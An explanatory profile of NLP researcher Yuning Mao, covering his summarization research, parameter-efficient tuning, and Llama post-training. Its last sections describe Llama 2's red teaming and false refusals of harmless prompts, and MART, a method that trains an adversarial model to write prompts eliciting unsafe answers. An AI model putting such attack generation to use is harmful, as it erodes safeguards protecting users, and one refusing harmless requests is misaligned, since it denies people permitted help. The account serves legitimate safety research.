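# Yuning Mao: from doctoral research on text summarization to safety work on Meta's Llama models

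## Career outline and doctoral research at Illinois

Yuning Mao is a researcher in natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that gets machines to read and write human language. He received his doctorate from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2022 with a dissertation on automatic summarization. He then joined Meta, where he worked on training the Llama language models and making their answers safer. His research goal, according to his speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, is to help people get information and knowledge from unstructured content, mostly ordinary text.

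Most of the dates below come from The Org's *Yuning Mao*, an entry in a third-party staff directory, rather than from his own CV. The entry agrees with the university's record of his degree and with his publications wherever they overlap.

| Period | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2017 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Bachelor's degree in computer science |
| August 2017 to May 2022 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Research on text generation and summarization under Jiawei Han |
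| During the doctorate | Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook AI | Internships on taxonomy construction, question answering and cheaper ways of adapting language models |
| From June 2022 | Meta | Post-training of Llama 2 and Llama 3 |

Post-training is all the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and it makes the model follow instructions, answer well and avoid harm. Meta's GenAI organisation produced Llama 2 in 2023.

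Where Mao worked in late 2026 is unclear. The Org's entry gives August 2025 as the end of his time at Meta but, in the same sentence, describes him as "currently" there, so the date may only show when the page was last updated. Meta was reorganising its AI work that summer. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, had become chief scientist of a new superintelligence group and would report to Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. A paper on search agents from January 2026, revised that July, lists Mao under Meta Superintelligence Labs. This is decent evidence that he moved into the new group, but weaker evidence that he was still there in 2026, because affiliations often record where researchers did the work. His most recent public appearance was in July 2026, as one of nine organisers of a tutorial on removing or changing knowledge in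 trained generative models. Neither the tutorial abstract, *Knowledge Control for Responsible Generative AI* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), nor the ACL 2026 conference programme gives his employer.

The doctoral years are much better documented. *Yuning Mao*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists ten conference papers between 2018 and 2022 with Mao as first author, and Han co-wrote all ten. In this field the first author usually did most of the work, so it is fair to read these papers as Mao's own research under Han's supervision. The same can't be assumed of a paper that lists him sixth of eight authors.

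### Language models, fine-tuning and hallucination

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a large amount of text, before anyone adapts it to a task. Given "she poured the tea into a", it should assign a high probability to "cup" and a low one to "Tuesday". Each wrong prediction during training slightly changes the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. After enough text, the network has learned grammar, many facts, and which words tend to follow others. Facebook researchers trained BART, a model that appears in Mao's papers, on a variant of this exercise in which it had to restore passages of text they had damaged.

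Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it normally changes all the model's parameters. For summarization, each example is a document paired with a good summary. These examples cost money because someone has to write the summaries, and summarizing a physics paper takes someone who understands physics.

A hallucination is a fluent statement that the source or the facts do not support. If an article reports that a company cut 200 jobs but doesn't say where, a model that writes that the company cut 200 jobs in Ohio has hallucinated the location. Abstractive summarizers can make things up in this way because they write new sentences. Extractive summarizers copy whole sentences from the source, so they can mislead by leaving things out but can't easily make things up.

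### The dissertation: guidance in place of labelled data

In *Guided text summarization with limited supervision*, Mao (2022) identifies two problems in text summarization, a lack of high-quality training data and hallucination. He attributes both to the practice of giving a neural model pairs of documents and summaries and expecting it to learn the rest by itself. He proposes giving the model explicit guidance. Other researchers had also tried guidance, mostly with plenty of labelled examples, but Mao worked on the harder case of having few or none.

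He divides the guidance by source. Some of it needs no human input. It can come from the documents themselves, for instance from their layout or how much they repeat each other, or from neighbouring documents that supply background. The rest comes from the user. An ordinary summarizer gives every reader the same output, although one reader may care about a single company in the story and another may want three sentences instead of one.

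GranuSum is a summarization system that lets users vary how detailed a summary is. Ming Zhong led the work, and Mao was fourth author. According to the abstract on Mao's ACL Anthology author page, GranuSum treats events as the basic units of a text, ranks them by importance, and writes a summary around however many events it receives, so eight events produce a fuller summary than two. It needs no human-written summaries for training.

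The dissertation's abstract focuses far more on scarce data than on hallucination. Nearly every kind of guidance it describes is a substitute for labelled examples, and none specifically targets hallucination. Mao's closest work on that problem from those years is a 2020 preprint with Xiang Ren, Heng Ji and Han on keeping summaries factually consistent by constraining what the model may generate. Mao returned to the problem at Meta, as fifth of twelve authors on a 2025 paper about FenCE, a model that checks another model's answers claim by claim against source documents and writes a critique of each. Training a small Llama 3 chat model on answers that FenCE had revised and scored raised its factuality rate by 14.45% on a standard test, according to *Yuning Mao*.

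### Summaries without summarizers' labour

The redundancy problem is easiest to see with news. If ten outlets cover the same flood and each opens with the river bursting its banks, a program that picks sentences only by importance will include all ten openings.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-document Summarization with Maximal Marginal Relevance-guided Reinforcement Learning*, started from a remedy that dates from 1998. Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, builds a summary one sentence at a time and gives each candidate sentence *s* this score:

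score(*s*) = λ · S(*s*, *D*) − (1 − λ) · max R(*s*, *e*)

S(*s*, *D*) is the sentence's salience, meaning how similar it is to the document set *D* as a whole. R(*s*, *e*) is its similarity to a sentence *e* that is already in the summary, and the formula takes the worst case, the closest match. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much salience counts against repetition. Here is a made-up example with λ at 0.5:

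| Sentence | Salience | Score, first pick | Similarity to the first pick | Score, second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river burst its banks on Tuesday night. | 0.90 | 0.450 | (already in) | (already in) |
| On Tuesday night the river overflowed. | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.90 | −0.025 |
| The city moved 4,000 people into schools. | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.10 | 0.250 |

The summary is still empty, so there is nothing to repeat, and the first sentence is chosen on salience alone. In the next round, the second sentence's score drops from 0.425 to below zero because it nearly copies the first. The sentence about the schools is added instead, although it is the least salient of the three.

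MMR is fast and needs no training, but it compares surface features of sentences and doesn't consider the summary as a whole. Neural summarizers can learn richer representations of sentences, but they need training data, and very little is available for summarizing multiple documents. The multi-document collection DUC 2003 has 30 training examples, compared with 287,000 in a standard single-document news collection.

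The 2020 system, RL-MMR, combines the two. A neural network reads every sentence in the context of its document, picks sentences one by one, and determines when to stop. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of choices, receives a reward for the result, and shifts towards choices that brought higher rewards. Each picked sentence receives a reward for its overlap with a human-written summary, and the finished summary receives another. The second reward discourages repetition, because a repeated sentence takes up space without covering anything new.

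The remaining problem was how to feed the MMR scores into the network. Earlier systems used a ranker to keep only the top 7 or 15 sentences, although a set of documents averages 265. If the ranker ranks a good sentence too low, the network never receives it. RL-MMR turns the scores into weights and multiplies each sentence's representation by its weight, so a low-ranked sentence has less influence but is still available to the network.

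Summaries are usually scored with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written reference on a scale of 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. On the DUC 2004 test, RL-MMR scored 38.56 in ROUGE-1, up from 35.93 for the fine-tuned neural system that Mao's team built on. On TAC 2011 it scored 39.65, up from 37.13. Adding an old formula to a newer network gave a solid gain, but the lead over the best rival systems was smaller. It was about two points on TAC 2011 and under half a point on DUC 2004, where a purely statistical method from 2012 had reached 38.10. DUC 2004 also left little room for improvement, since even picking sentences with the reference summary in view scores only 39.67.

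RL-MMR makes better use of 30 examples. Two years later, Mao addressed the shortage of examples by finding a large source of sentences that could serve as summaries, though they weren't written for that purpose. Mao, Zhong and Han (2022) observed in *CiteSum* that when one scientific paper cites another, the citing sentence often says briefly what the cited paper did. Their example is a paper on the Domain Transfer Network, whose abstract is mostly about functions, loss terms and regularisation. A later paper says in one sentence that Taigman and colleagues proposed the network to map a sample from one domain to its counterpart in another, and that it did well on small images of faces and digits.

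Many citing sentences are useless for this purpose ("we take our data from..."), so most of the work was filtering. The team began with a corpus of 136 million papers, of which 9 million had both full text and citation information. They kept only sentences that cite a single paper and appear in Related Work sections, where authors tend to describe other people's research, which left about 426,000. They then compared each sentence with the abstract of the paper it cites, and kept it only if at least half its words and a fifth of its word pairs appeared there and it passed a similar test on word order. About one in five sentences met these criteria.

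The resulting collection, CiteSum, has 92,946 examples, nearly 30 times as many as the 3,229 in SciTLDR, an earlier collection that relied on authors and human annotators. No one had to write summaries for CiteSum. It leans heavily towards computer science, because papers in that field are the ones that tend to have a Related Work section.

Two annotators checked the quality of the filtered data by rating 50 pairs. The ratings were 42% accurate, 28% mostly accurate, 20% partially accurate and 10% false or misleading. (The paper's text gives the combined share of accurate and mostly accurate pairs as 80%, but its own breakdown adds up to 70%.) In the paper's showcase example, the citing sentence mentions "small resolution" images, but the abstract does not mention resolution. Training on this pair slightly encourages a model to hallucinate, because it rewards a statement that the input does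 not support. The filter limits this problem, but the dissertation's goals of easily collected data and faithful summaries still conflict here.

CiteSum was still useful as training data. The team fine-tuned BART on it to produce CITES, then tested CITES on SciTLDR without training it on any SciTLDR examples. It beat most systems trained on the full set, including BART. Part of the gain came from matching the style of SciTLDR summaries, which tend to open with "We" or "This paper", so the team made CITES begin with "This paper". With 128 SciTLDR examples, it set a new best score. More surprisingly, the benefit carried over to news. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, CITES scored 7.2 ROUGE-1 points above plain BART when neither had trained on any XSum examples. So CITES had partly learned how to reduce a text to one sentence, whatever the subject.

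### Trees of concepts

Mao's first paper at Illinois was about taxonomies rather than summarization. A taxonomy arranges terms in a tree from broader to narrower, with "drink" above "tea" and "tea" above "green tea". Online shops use these trees to sort their goods, and search engines use them to match a search for tea with pages about green tea. People build most taxonomies by hand, which is slow, and the trees become outdated as soon as new products or words appear.

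The 2018 paper *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Taxonomy Induction*, which Mao wrote with Ren, Han and two others, describes a program that builds the tree from a list of terms. Reinforcement learning suits the task because the program's choices depend on each other. If it places "tea" under "furniture", then "green tea" also falls under "furniture", even when it is correctly placed under "tea". A reward based on the finished tree accounts for such errors, unlike a separate score for each pair of terms. The summarization method RL-MMR also ends a summary by choosing a special "stop" action, a device that Mao and colleagues credit to Mao's papers of 2018 and 2019.

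Octet, from 2020, takes on the more practical job of adding new terms to an existing tree, in this case the catalogue of an online shop. Mao was first author, with Han and co-authors from his time at Amazon. Octet is self-supervised, meaning that it takes its training examples from the material itself. The existing tree already records where thousands of terms belong, so no one has to label anything. CiteSum avoided labelling in a similar way two years later, in a different field. At the same conference as Octet, Mao was also eighteenth of 22 authors on AutoKnow, a much larger Amazon project for collecting knowledge about products. Judging by dblp's author lists, Octet was almost certainly the one he led.

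### Finding the right passage: from 2021 to Dr. Zero

During his Microsoft internship, Mao worked on open-domain question answering, in which a system must answer a question without being told which document contains the answer. The system first has to find a relevant passage, and keyword search does this badly when the question and passage use different words. For example, if the question is who wrote the novel about a one-legged captain hunting a whale, the best passage may mention "Moby-Dick" and "Herman Melville" but not the captain or the whale. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021), with Mao as first author, describes a method in which a language model first writes some likely relevant text, which is then added to the query. If that text includes "Moby-Dick", keyword search can match it to the passage. The generated text can contain some errors because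 it is used only to find the passage, and the answer comes from the passage itself.

Five years later, *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same problem for search agents. A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results, and searches again if needed. Training one normally takes many questions with known answers, and the paper describes an attempt to do it without them. Mao is sixth of the eight authors, so the paper is better evidence of what his colleagues at Meta were working on than of his own ideas, though its aim would have fit in his dissertation.

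Dr. Zero starts with two copies of the same model. One, the proposer, writes questions with the help of a search engine over Wikipedia. The other, the solver, tries to answer each question several times. The proposer is rewarded for the difficulty of questions that the solver gets right only some of the time. It gets no such reward if every attempt succeeds, because the question was too easy, or if every attempt fails, because the question was too hard or broken. As the solver improves, questions that were once hard enough become too easy, and the proposer has to find harder ones.

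Judging one question takes a lot of computation because it requires several rounds of searching and reading. Common training methods add to this by generating a batch of alternatives for each prompt and comparing each one with the batch's average. The paper's method instead groups questions that need the same number of steps, or hops. "Who directed this film?" takes one hop, and "Where was the director of this film born?" takes two. A two-hop question is compared with other two-hop questions, so the proposer no longer has to write a batch for every prompt.

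Dr. Zero was tested with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, and an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. The main comparison was with Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-labelled questions. The smaller Dr. Zero model beat Search-R1 on the three simpler sets by 22.9%, 6.5% and 18.4% in relative terms, and the two were about level when averaged over all seven. The larger model fell slightly short of Search-R1 overall, reaching roughly 90% of its performance on multi-hop questions. These are strong results for a system trained without human-written questions, but absolute accuracy was low on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where both sizes of Dr. Zero got only about one question in ten right.

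The improvement also stopped quickly. Over three rounds of training, the small model's average rose from 0.304 to 0.319 and then 0.326. The larger model's rose from 0.366 to 0.372, then fell to 0.360, and further rounds brought little or no improvement for either. The paper attributes part of the problem to a technical fault, more frequent in the larger model, in which the numerical codes for pieces of text stopped matching from one search step to the next. It also notes that the tests do not show whether the solver had learned to search better or to reason better about the passages it found.

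## UniPELT and the move to Meta

Mao first worked with Meta before he graduated, as an intern at Meta AI, the research division formerly called Facebook AI. He studied how to adapt a language model to a new task without retraining and storing the whole model. The project had little to do with summarization, but like his dissertation it dealt with tasks that have few training examples. *UniPELT* (Mao, Mathias et al., 2021) combined three existing methods in one model and added small trained gates that set how much each method contributes. The final version appeared at the ACL conference in Dublin in May 2022, the month before Mao joined Meta.

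### The cost of a copy for every task

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each task produces another complete model to store. BERT-base, the small Google model the team used for its main experiments, has 110 million parameters. Copies for twenty tasks would total 2.2 billion parameters, which still fit easily on a laptop. Twenty copies of a model with 70 billion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a server would have to load the right copy before answering a request. Training also needs far more memory than running a finished model, because the computer has to keep several extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines.

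Parameter-efficient tuning keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of parameters, which most methods add to the model. Twenty tasks can then share one copy of BERT, with a small extra file for each. Training fewer parameters may also help when examples are scarce, because the model has less capacity to memorise them.

### Adapters, prefix-tuning and LoRA

BERT-base has 12 layers and represents each word (strictly, each piece of a word) as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer consists mainly of attention and a feedforward network. Attention updates each word's vector with information from the other words in the text. It computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, then compares each word's query with the keys of all the words. The closer a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value is mixed in. In "the bank raised its rates", the vector for "bank"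 can pick up information from "rates" and shift towards the financial meaning. The feedforward network then processes each word's vector separately.

An adapter is a small extra layer after the feedforward network. It compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 48, applies a simple nonlinear function, and expands the result back to 768. This compression limits the new parameters to about 895,000 across all 12 layers.

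Prefix-tuning adds ten trained keys and ten trained values to the attention mechanism in each layer, as if ten invisible words stood in front of the text. The model can draw information from these vectors as it would from real words, and training adjusts the vectors to help with the task. The method uses 184,000 parameters.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes weight matrices, in this case the grids of numbers that turn a word's vector into its query and value. For a 768-by-768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries, LoRA trains two thin matrices, one 768 by 8 and the other 8 by 768, and multiplies them to get a full-sized change from only 12,288 numbers. This makes the change less flexible, since it can alter the vectors in only eight independent directions. LoRA needs 295,000 parameters in all. A fixed scaling factor sets the strength of the change, and Mao and colleagues found no single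 value that worked well across tasks.

No method was best everywhere. With 100 training examples, LoRA scored 0.09 out of 100 at spotting duplicate questions, where adapters scored 60.88. With 1,000 examples, prefix-tuning beat adapters by almost five points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Anyone choosing a method would have had to try all three on the task at hand. (The team also tried BitFit, which trains only the constants that the model adds in its calculations, and left it out because it usually did worst.)

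### How the gates work

UniPELT puts all three methods into every layer and gives each its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the method's effect. A very small network computes the gate from the vectors that enter that part of the layer. As *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient tuning, explains, the network reduces each word's vector to a single score. A sigmoid function converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the average over all the words becomes the gate. For the adapter, the gate then enters this formula:

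output = gate × adapter output + original input

The original input is the feedforward network's output vector, and it passes through in full whatever the gate's value. In a made-up example with a three-word text, one of the 768 numbers in a vector is 1.20 in the original input and 0.50 in the adapter output.

| Gate | Scores for the three words | After the sigmoid | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
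| Open | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 0.95, 0.88, 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 × 0.50 + 1.20 = 1.64 |
| Nearly closed | −4.0, −3.5, −4.5 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.50 + 1.20 = 1.21 |

When the adapter's gate is nearly closed, the layer behaves almost as if it had no adapter. LoRA's gate replaces the fixed scaling factor with one that can vary. The prefix gate shrinks the trained keys and values but can't remove them completely, because attention always gives some weight to every word, real or invisible.

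The small networks that set the gates are trained together with the three methods, so a gate tends to rise where its method improves the answers. Each gate also depends on the text, so the model can rely more on the adapter for one sentence and more on LoRA for another. The methods act one after another, and the adapter receives vectors that the prefix and LoRA have already changed. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) simplifies this by presenting UniPELT as a weighted sum of its methods.

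### Results on GLUE

The team tested UniPELT on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. They trained on 100, 500, 1,000 or all the available examples for each task. With seven methods and repeats, this came to more than 1,000 training runs. The averages below combine different kinds of score, so they are useful only for comparing methods.

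| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | UniPELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.02 | 58.24 | 47.99 | 49.26 | 62.59 |
| 500 | 68.93 | 68.02 | 67.32 | 65.86 | 69.98 |
| 1,000 | 71.93 | 70.95 | 71.81 | 72.28 | 73.31 |
| All | 82.67 | 83.02 | 82.07 | 82.20 | 83.50 |

UniPELT had the best average at every training set size, but its large lead with 100 examples depends heavily on one task. At that size it beat adapters, the best single method, by 4.35 points on average. Well over half of this lead comes from the grammar task, where UniPELT scored 23.62 and adapters scored 2.02, and UniPELT's grammar score varied a lot from run to run. On the other seven tasks, the average lead was about 1.9 points, which is still a useful gain. With the full data, UniPELT led adapters by only about half a point. That lead is weak evidence of a real difference because it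 compares best results rather than averages over several runs.

A tougher comparison is with choosing the best of the three methods for each task, which would average 60.60 with 100 examples, 70.02 with 500 and 73.19 with 1,000. UniPELT scored higher with 100 examples and about the same with 500 and 1,000, so it roughly matched the best choice without anyone having to know in advance which method would do best.

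The gates were necessary for this. Trained on all the data, a version that combined only adapters and prefix-tuning averaged 83.12. Without gates, its average fell to 82.23, below that of adapters alone.

### The price of combining methods, and LoRA's success

UniPELT trains about 1.4 million parameters, or 1.26% of the number in BERT-base. Twenty tasks would therefore need about 138 million stored parameters, including the shared model, compared with 2.2 billion for full copies. Training took 67% as long as full fine-tuning, but the finished model took 27% longer to produce an answer. Each of the three methods alone added 5% to 14%. Mao's team considered this slowdown small, since the larger version of BERT takes about three times as long as the base model.

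The added complexity is harder to measure. Three methods and their gates have to work together, which *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* warns takes careful tuning. It is also easier to make mistakes. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning With Adapters* (2024) reports that a public software package set UniPELT's LoRA scaling value to 8, where the original used 2. UniPELT was worth the added complexity for someone with 100 examples and no time to compare methods, but with thousands of examples, a single method was simpler and nearly as good.

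Most people now use a single method, nearly always LoRA. In June 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, published *Beyond LoRA*, a post encouraging its users to consider alternatives. The post reports that among 20,834 model descriptions on the site that mention exactly one parameter-efficient method, 98.4% mention LoRA. Speed is probably one reason. Once training ends, LoRA's change is a fixed matrix, so developers can add it to the original weights and the model runs as fast as before. UniPELT's gates vary with every input, so its parts have to stay separate.

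LoRA also proved stronger than the GLUE averages suggested. Thinking Machines found that it matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples, but fell behind when the training data exceeded what its few parameters could absorb. LoRA worked much better when applied to the feedforward networks than to attention alone. Mao's team had applied it only to attention, as its inventors recommended, so LoRA alone might now provide some of the benefit that UniPELT got from adapters after the feedforward network. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two kinds of training leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when the models score similarly.

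### Collaborators at Meta

UniPELT's last author is Madian Khabsa of Meta AI. The last author is usually the senior researcher on a project, so Khabsa probably oversaw Mao's internship, though their joint papers list Khabsa's affiliation but no job title. Mao and Khabsa kept working together after Mao joined the company. Two papers from 2023 have Anastasia Razdaibiedina of the University of Toronto as first author, Mao as second, and Khabsa further down the list. Razdaibiedina did the earlier one as a Meta AI intern, and Mao may well have helped supervise that internship.

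Both papers concern prompt tuning, a relative of prefix-tuning that adds trained vectors, together called a soft prompt, only at the model's input. *Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) deals with models that have to learn one task after another, where ordinary fine-tuning tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier. The method trains a new soft prompt for each task, then freezes it so that later tasks can use it but not change it. On sequences of four text-classification tasks with Google's T5-large model, average accuracy after the last task was 75.1%, compared with 52.7% for the previous best method and 28.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the lead probably comes from keeping the prompts separate. In a longer test with 15 tasks and 20 examples per class, completely separate prompts scored 69.8, and Progressive Prompts raised this to 76.2. The method requires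 the task for each input to be identified.

Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Prompt Tuning*, tried to make soft prompts more reliable. They passed each prompt vector through a small network and added the original vector to the output. After training, they could discard the network and keep only the new vectors. With prompts of 100 vectors, the average score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, rose from 63.1 to 70.5 for T5-base but stayed at 74.5 for T5-large. Full fine-tuning still scored higher on both models, at 76.2 and 82.3. The gain in stability was more convincing, because T5-large's average varied by less than two points when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, went from 0.01 to 10. *PEFT-Bench* (2025), which compared seven methods on 27 datasets, still found soft prompts harder to train than the alternatives and in need of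 extensive tuning.

Mao's publication record shows that he and Khabsa worked closely together. They share 11 works listed on dblp up to February 2026, counting a preprint and its conference version as one, and Khabsa is last author on five of them. Rui Hou, who also co-wrote UniPELT, appears on nine of the 11. These totals include the Llama 2 report, which has dozens of authors and is therefore weak evidence of close collaboration. The other shared works include a language model with a vocabulary of one million word pieces, a system that suggests hashtags for short videos, and the safety papers MART and Llama Guard. Mao is last author and Khabsa second to last on a February 2025 preprint about choosing varied training data, which suggests that Mao had taken on a more senior role.

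Qifan Wang has co-written five works with Mao, only two of which also involve Khabsa. Wang led APrompt in 2023, with Mao as second author. According to the abstract on Mao's ACL Anthology page, APrompt moves soft prompts from the input into the attention layers, adding trained queries, keys and values, and it outperformed full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE. M2PT, a 2024 paper with 14 authors including Wang and Mao, uses separate soft prompts for images and text.

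Khabsa and Hou last appear with Mao on a preprint from June 2025. Neither co-wrote the two later works in the record, from September 2025 and January 2026. Shaoliang Nie co-wrote both, and six of Mao's works in all, one more than Wang. Mao's closest colleagues may have changed when Meta reorganised its AI work that summer, but two works are too few to be sure.

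## Training Llama models to answer well and safely: LIMA, Llama 2 and MART

In 2023 Mao began publishing papers on training general chatbots rather than adapting models to single tasks. He was sixth of fifteen authors on LIMA in May, a core contributor to Llama 2 in July, and last author of MART in November. The MART team built on both earlier projects, starting with LIMA's training examples and scoring answers with Llama 2's reward models.

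### Instruction tuning, reward models and red teaming

A pre-trained language model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Asked "How do I get wine out of a carpet?", it may produce more questions about carpets, because web pages often list questions together. Instruction tuning mostly corrects this by fine-tuning the model on requests paired with good answers.

Writing good answers is slow, and picking the better of two is much quicker. Developers therefore usually add a stage in which people compare two answers to the same request. A reward model trained on those choices can then give any answer a score. For one comparison, the standard training loss is:

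loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Here *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which also produces UniPELT's gates. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.70, and training changes the reward model much more. The trained reward model can score thousands of answers without human help, and reinforcement learning can shift the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

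Red teaming, a term from computer security, means testing a model with adversarial prompts, which are meant to provoke unsafe answers, so that developers can fix the faults. The violation rate is the share of test prompts that the model answers unsafely.

### LIMA: a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little post-training a strong model needs. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's first Llama model, on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it the style and format of a good answer. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

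The team chose examples with varied requests and uniform answers. It took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 itself. It accepted only Stack Exchange answers that had a vote score of at least 10, were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and weren't written in the first person.

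Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. LIMA did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model that the team fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from a collection called Alpaca, about fifty times as much data as LIMA used. This comparison is the most informative because both models had the same pre-training, which therefore can't explain the difference.

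In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the quality of the training data also mattered more than the quantity. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised ChatGPT's helpfulness ratings by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no further gain. After the team added only 30 sample dialogues to LIMA's training set, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

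However, the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts itself, and the people who wrote them had been in close contact with those who wrote training prompts. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that good examples take a lot of effort to write, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky random choice of words can produce a weak answer.

Training on a thousand examples left LIMA weakest on safety, with far too many unsafe answers for a public chatbot. Only 13 of the examples showed the model how to turn down a harmful request. It answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implied.

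*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents the "less is more" idea. Meta's Llama 2 team came to a similar view of instruction tuning. It got better results when it set aside millions of outside examples and used 27,540 higher-quality ones it had collected. But the team also collected more than a million human comparisons of answers, so it clearly didn't think good examples were enough on their own.

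### Llama 2: separate scores for safety and helpfulness

The technical report *Llama 2* (2023) lists Mao among 28 core contributors but doesn't give their individual tasks. It describes safety tuning in three parts.

Annotators first wrote adversarial prompts and safe answers to them. A good answer had to address any immediate danger, explain the risks, and add further information where possible. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so the team instead had annotators write risky prompts and choose the safest of several answers. The team used these choices to train the safety reward model.

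In the last part, context distillation, the team put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt, recorded the answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This helped most when the original answer was bad but could make a good answer vague and preachy, so the team kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

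Helpfulness and safety had separate reward models because the two aims can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful to the person who asked for them but unsafe. On comparisons of safety, the safety model matched the human choice 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to 94.3% when annotators had called one answer significantly better, and fell to 55.3%, close to chance, when they saw almost no difference.

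During reinforcement learning, the safety score took priority if the prompt was marked as risky or that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score was used. In tests, 89% of the answers below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

More safety data made the model safer without lowering its average helpfulness score, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. These false refusals occurred on about 0.05% of ordinary prompts and were much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

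More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Over several rounds with the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful adversarial prompts per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Few organisations could afford to repeat the exercise for every new model.

For Llama 3, which Mao also worked on, Meta adopted direct preference optimization, according to *LLMs4All* (2025). This method trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Meta found that it worked better and needed less computation than the reinforcement learning used for Llama 2.

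### MART: two models trained against each other

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to automate red teaming. Suyu Ge, the first author, was at Illinois, and Jiawei Han, Mao's doctoral supervisor, is the second-to-last author. Mao is the last author and one of two contact authors, so he probably supervised the project. Of the three 2023 papers, *MART* is by far the best evidence of his own research interests.

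MART, short for Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, uses an adversarial model, which writes prompts, and a target model, which the team wants to make safer. Both started as the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned on LIMA's examples and 2,852 from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection. The team also wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts without answers, and used about 1,700 for training and 700 (752 in a later passage) for evaluation. Each prompt had labels for its topic and style of attack. The adversarial model first learned to take one prompt and write another with the same labels.

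Each round then has five steps:

1. The adversarial model receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target model answers the new prompts.
3. Llama 2's two reward models score every answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. If an answer's safety score is low, its prompt joins the adversarial model's training data, paired with the older prompt it came from.
5. If both scores are high, the answer joins the target model's training data.

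The team fine-tunes both models and repeats the process. The target model learns from its own best answers, so nobody has to write safe ones.

The requirement for two high scores matters because a model can be perfectly safe by refusing everything. If safety were the only test, flat refusals would fill the training data. Three scored answers from the paper show how the rule works:

| Target model's answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Decision |
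|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the swear words the user asked for | 0.02 | 0.61 | Rejected |
| Objects to a stereotype and refuses to help | 0.91 | 0.27 | Rejected |
| Warns that evading tax is illegal, then suggests legal ways to save | 0.91 | 0.85 | Kept |

The refusal is just as safe as the tax answer, but it gives the user no other help. Ge and colleagues tried different cutoffs and got the best results with 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness. Lower cutoffs admitted more training data but didn't always produce a better model, which fits LIMA's finding about quality.

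Sometimes too few answers passed. In the first round, the target model was still quite unsafe, so the team used context distillation to get better answers. In the last round, the team sampled several answers to each prompt to improve the chances of finding a good one.

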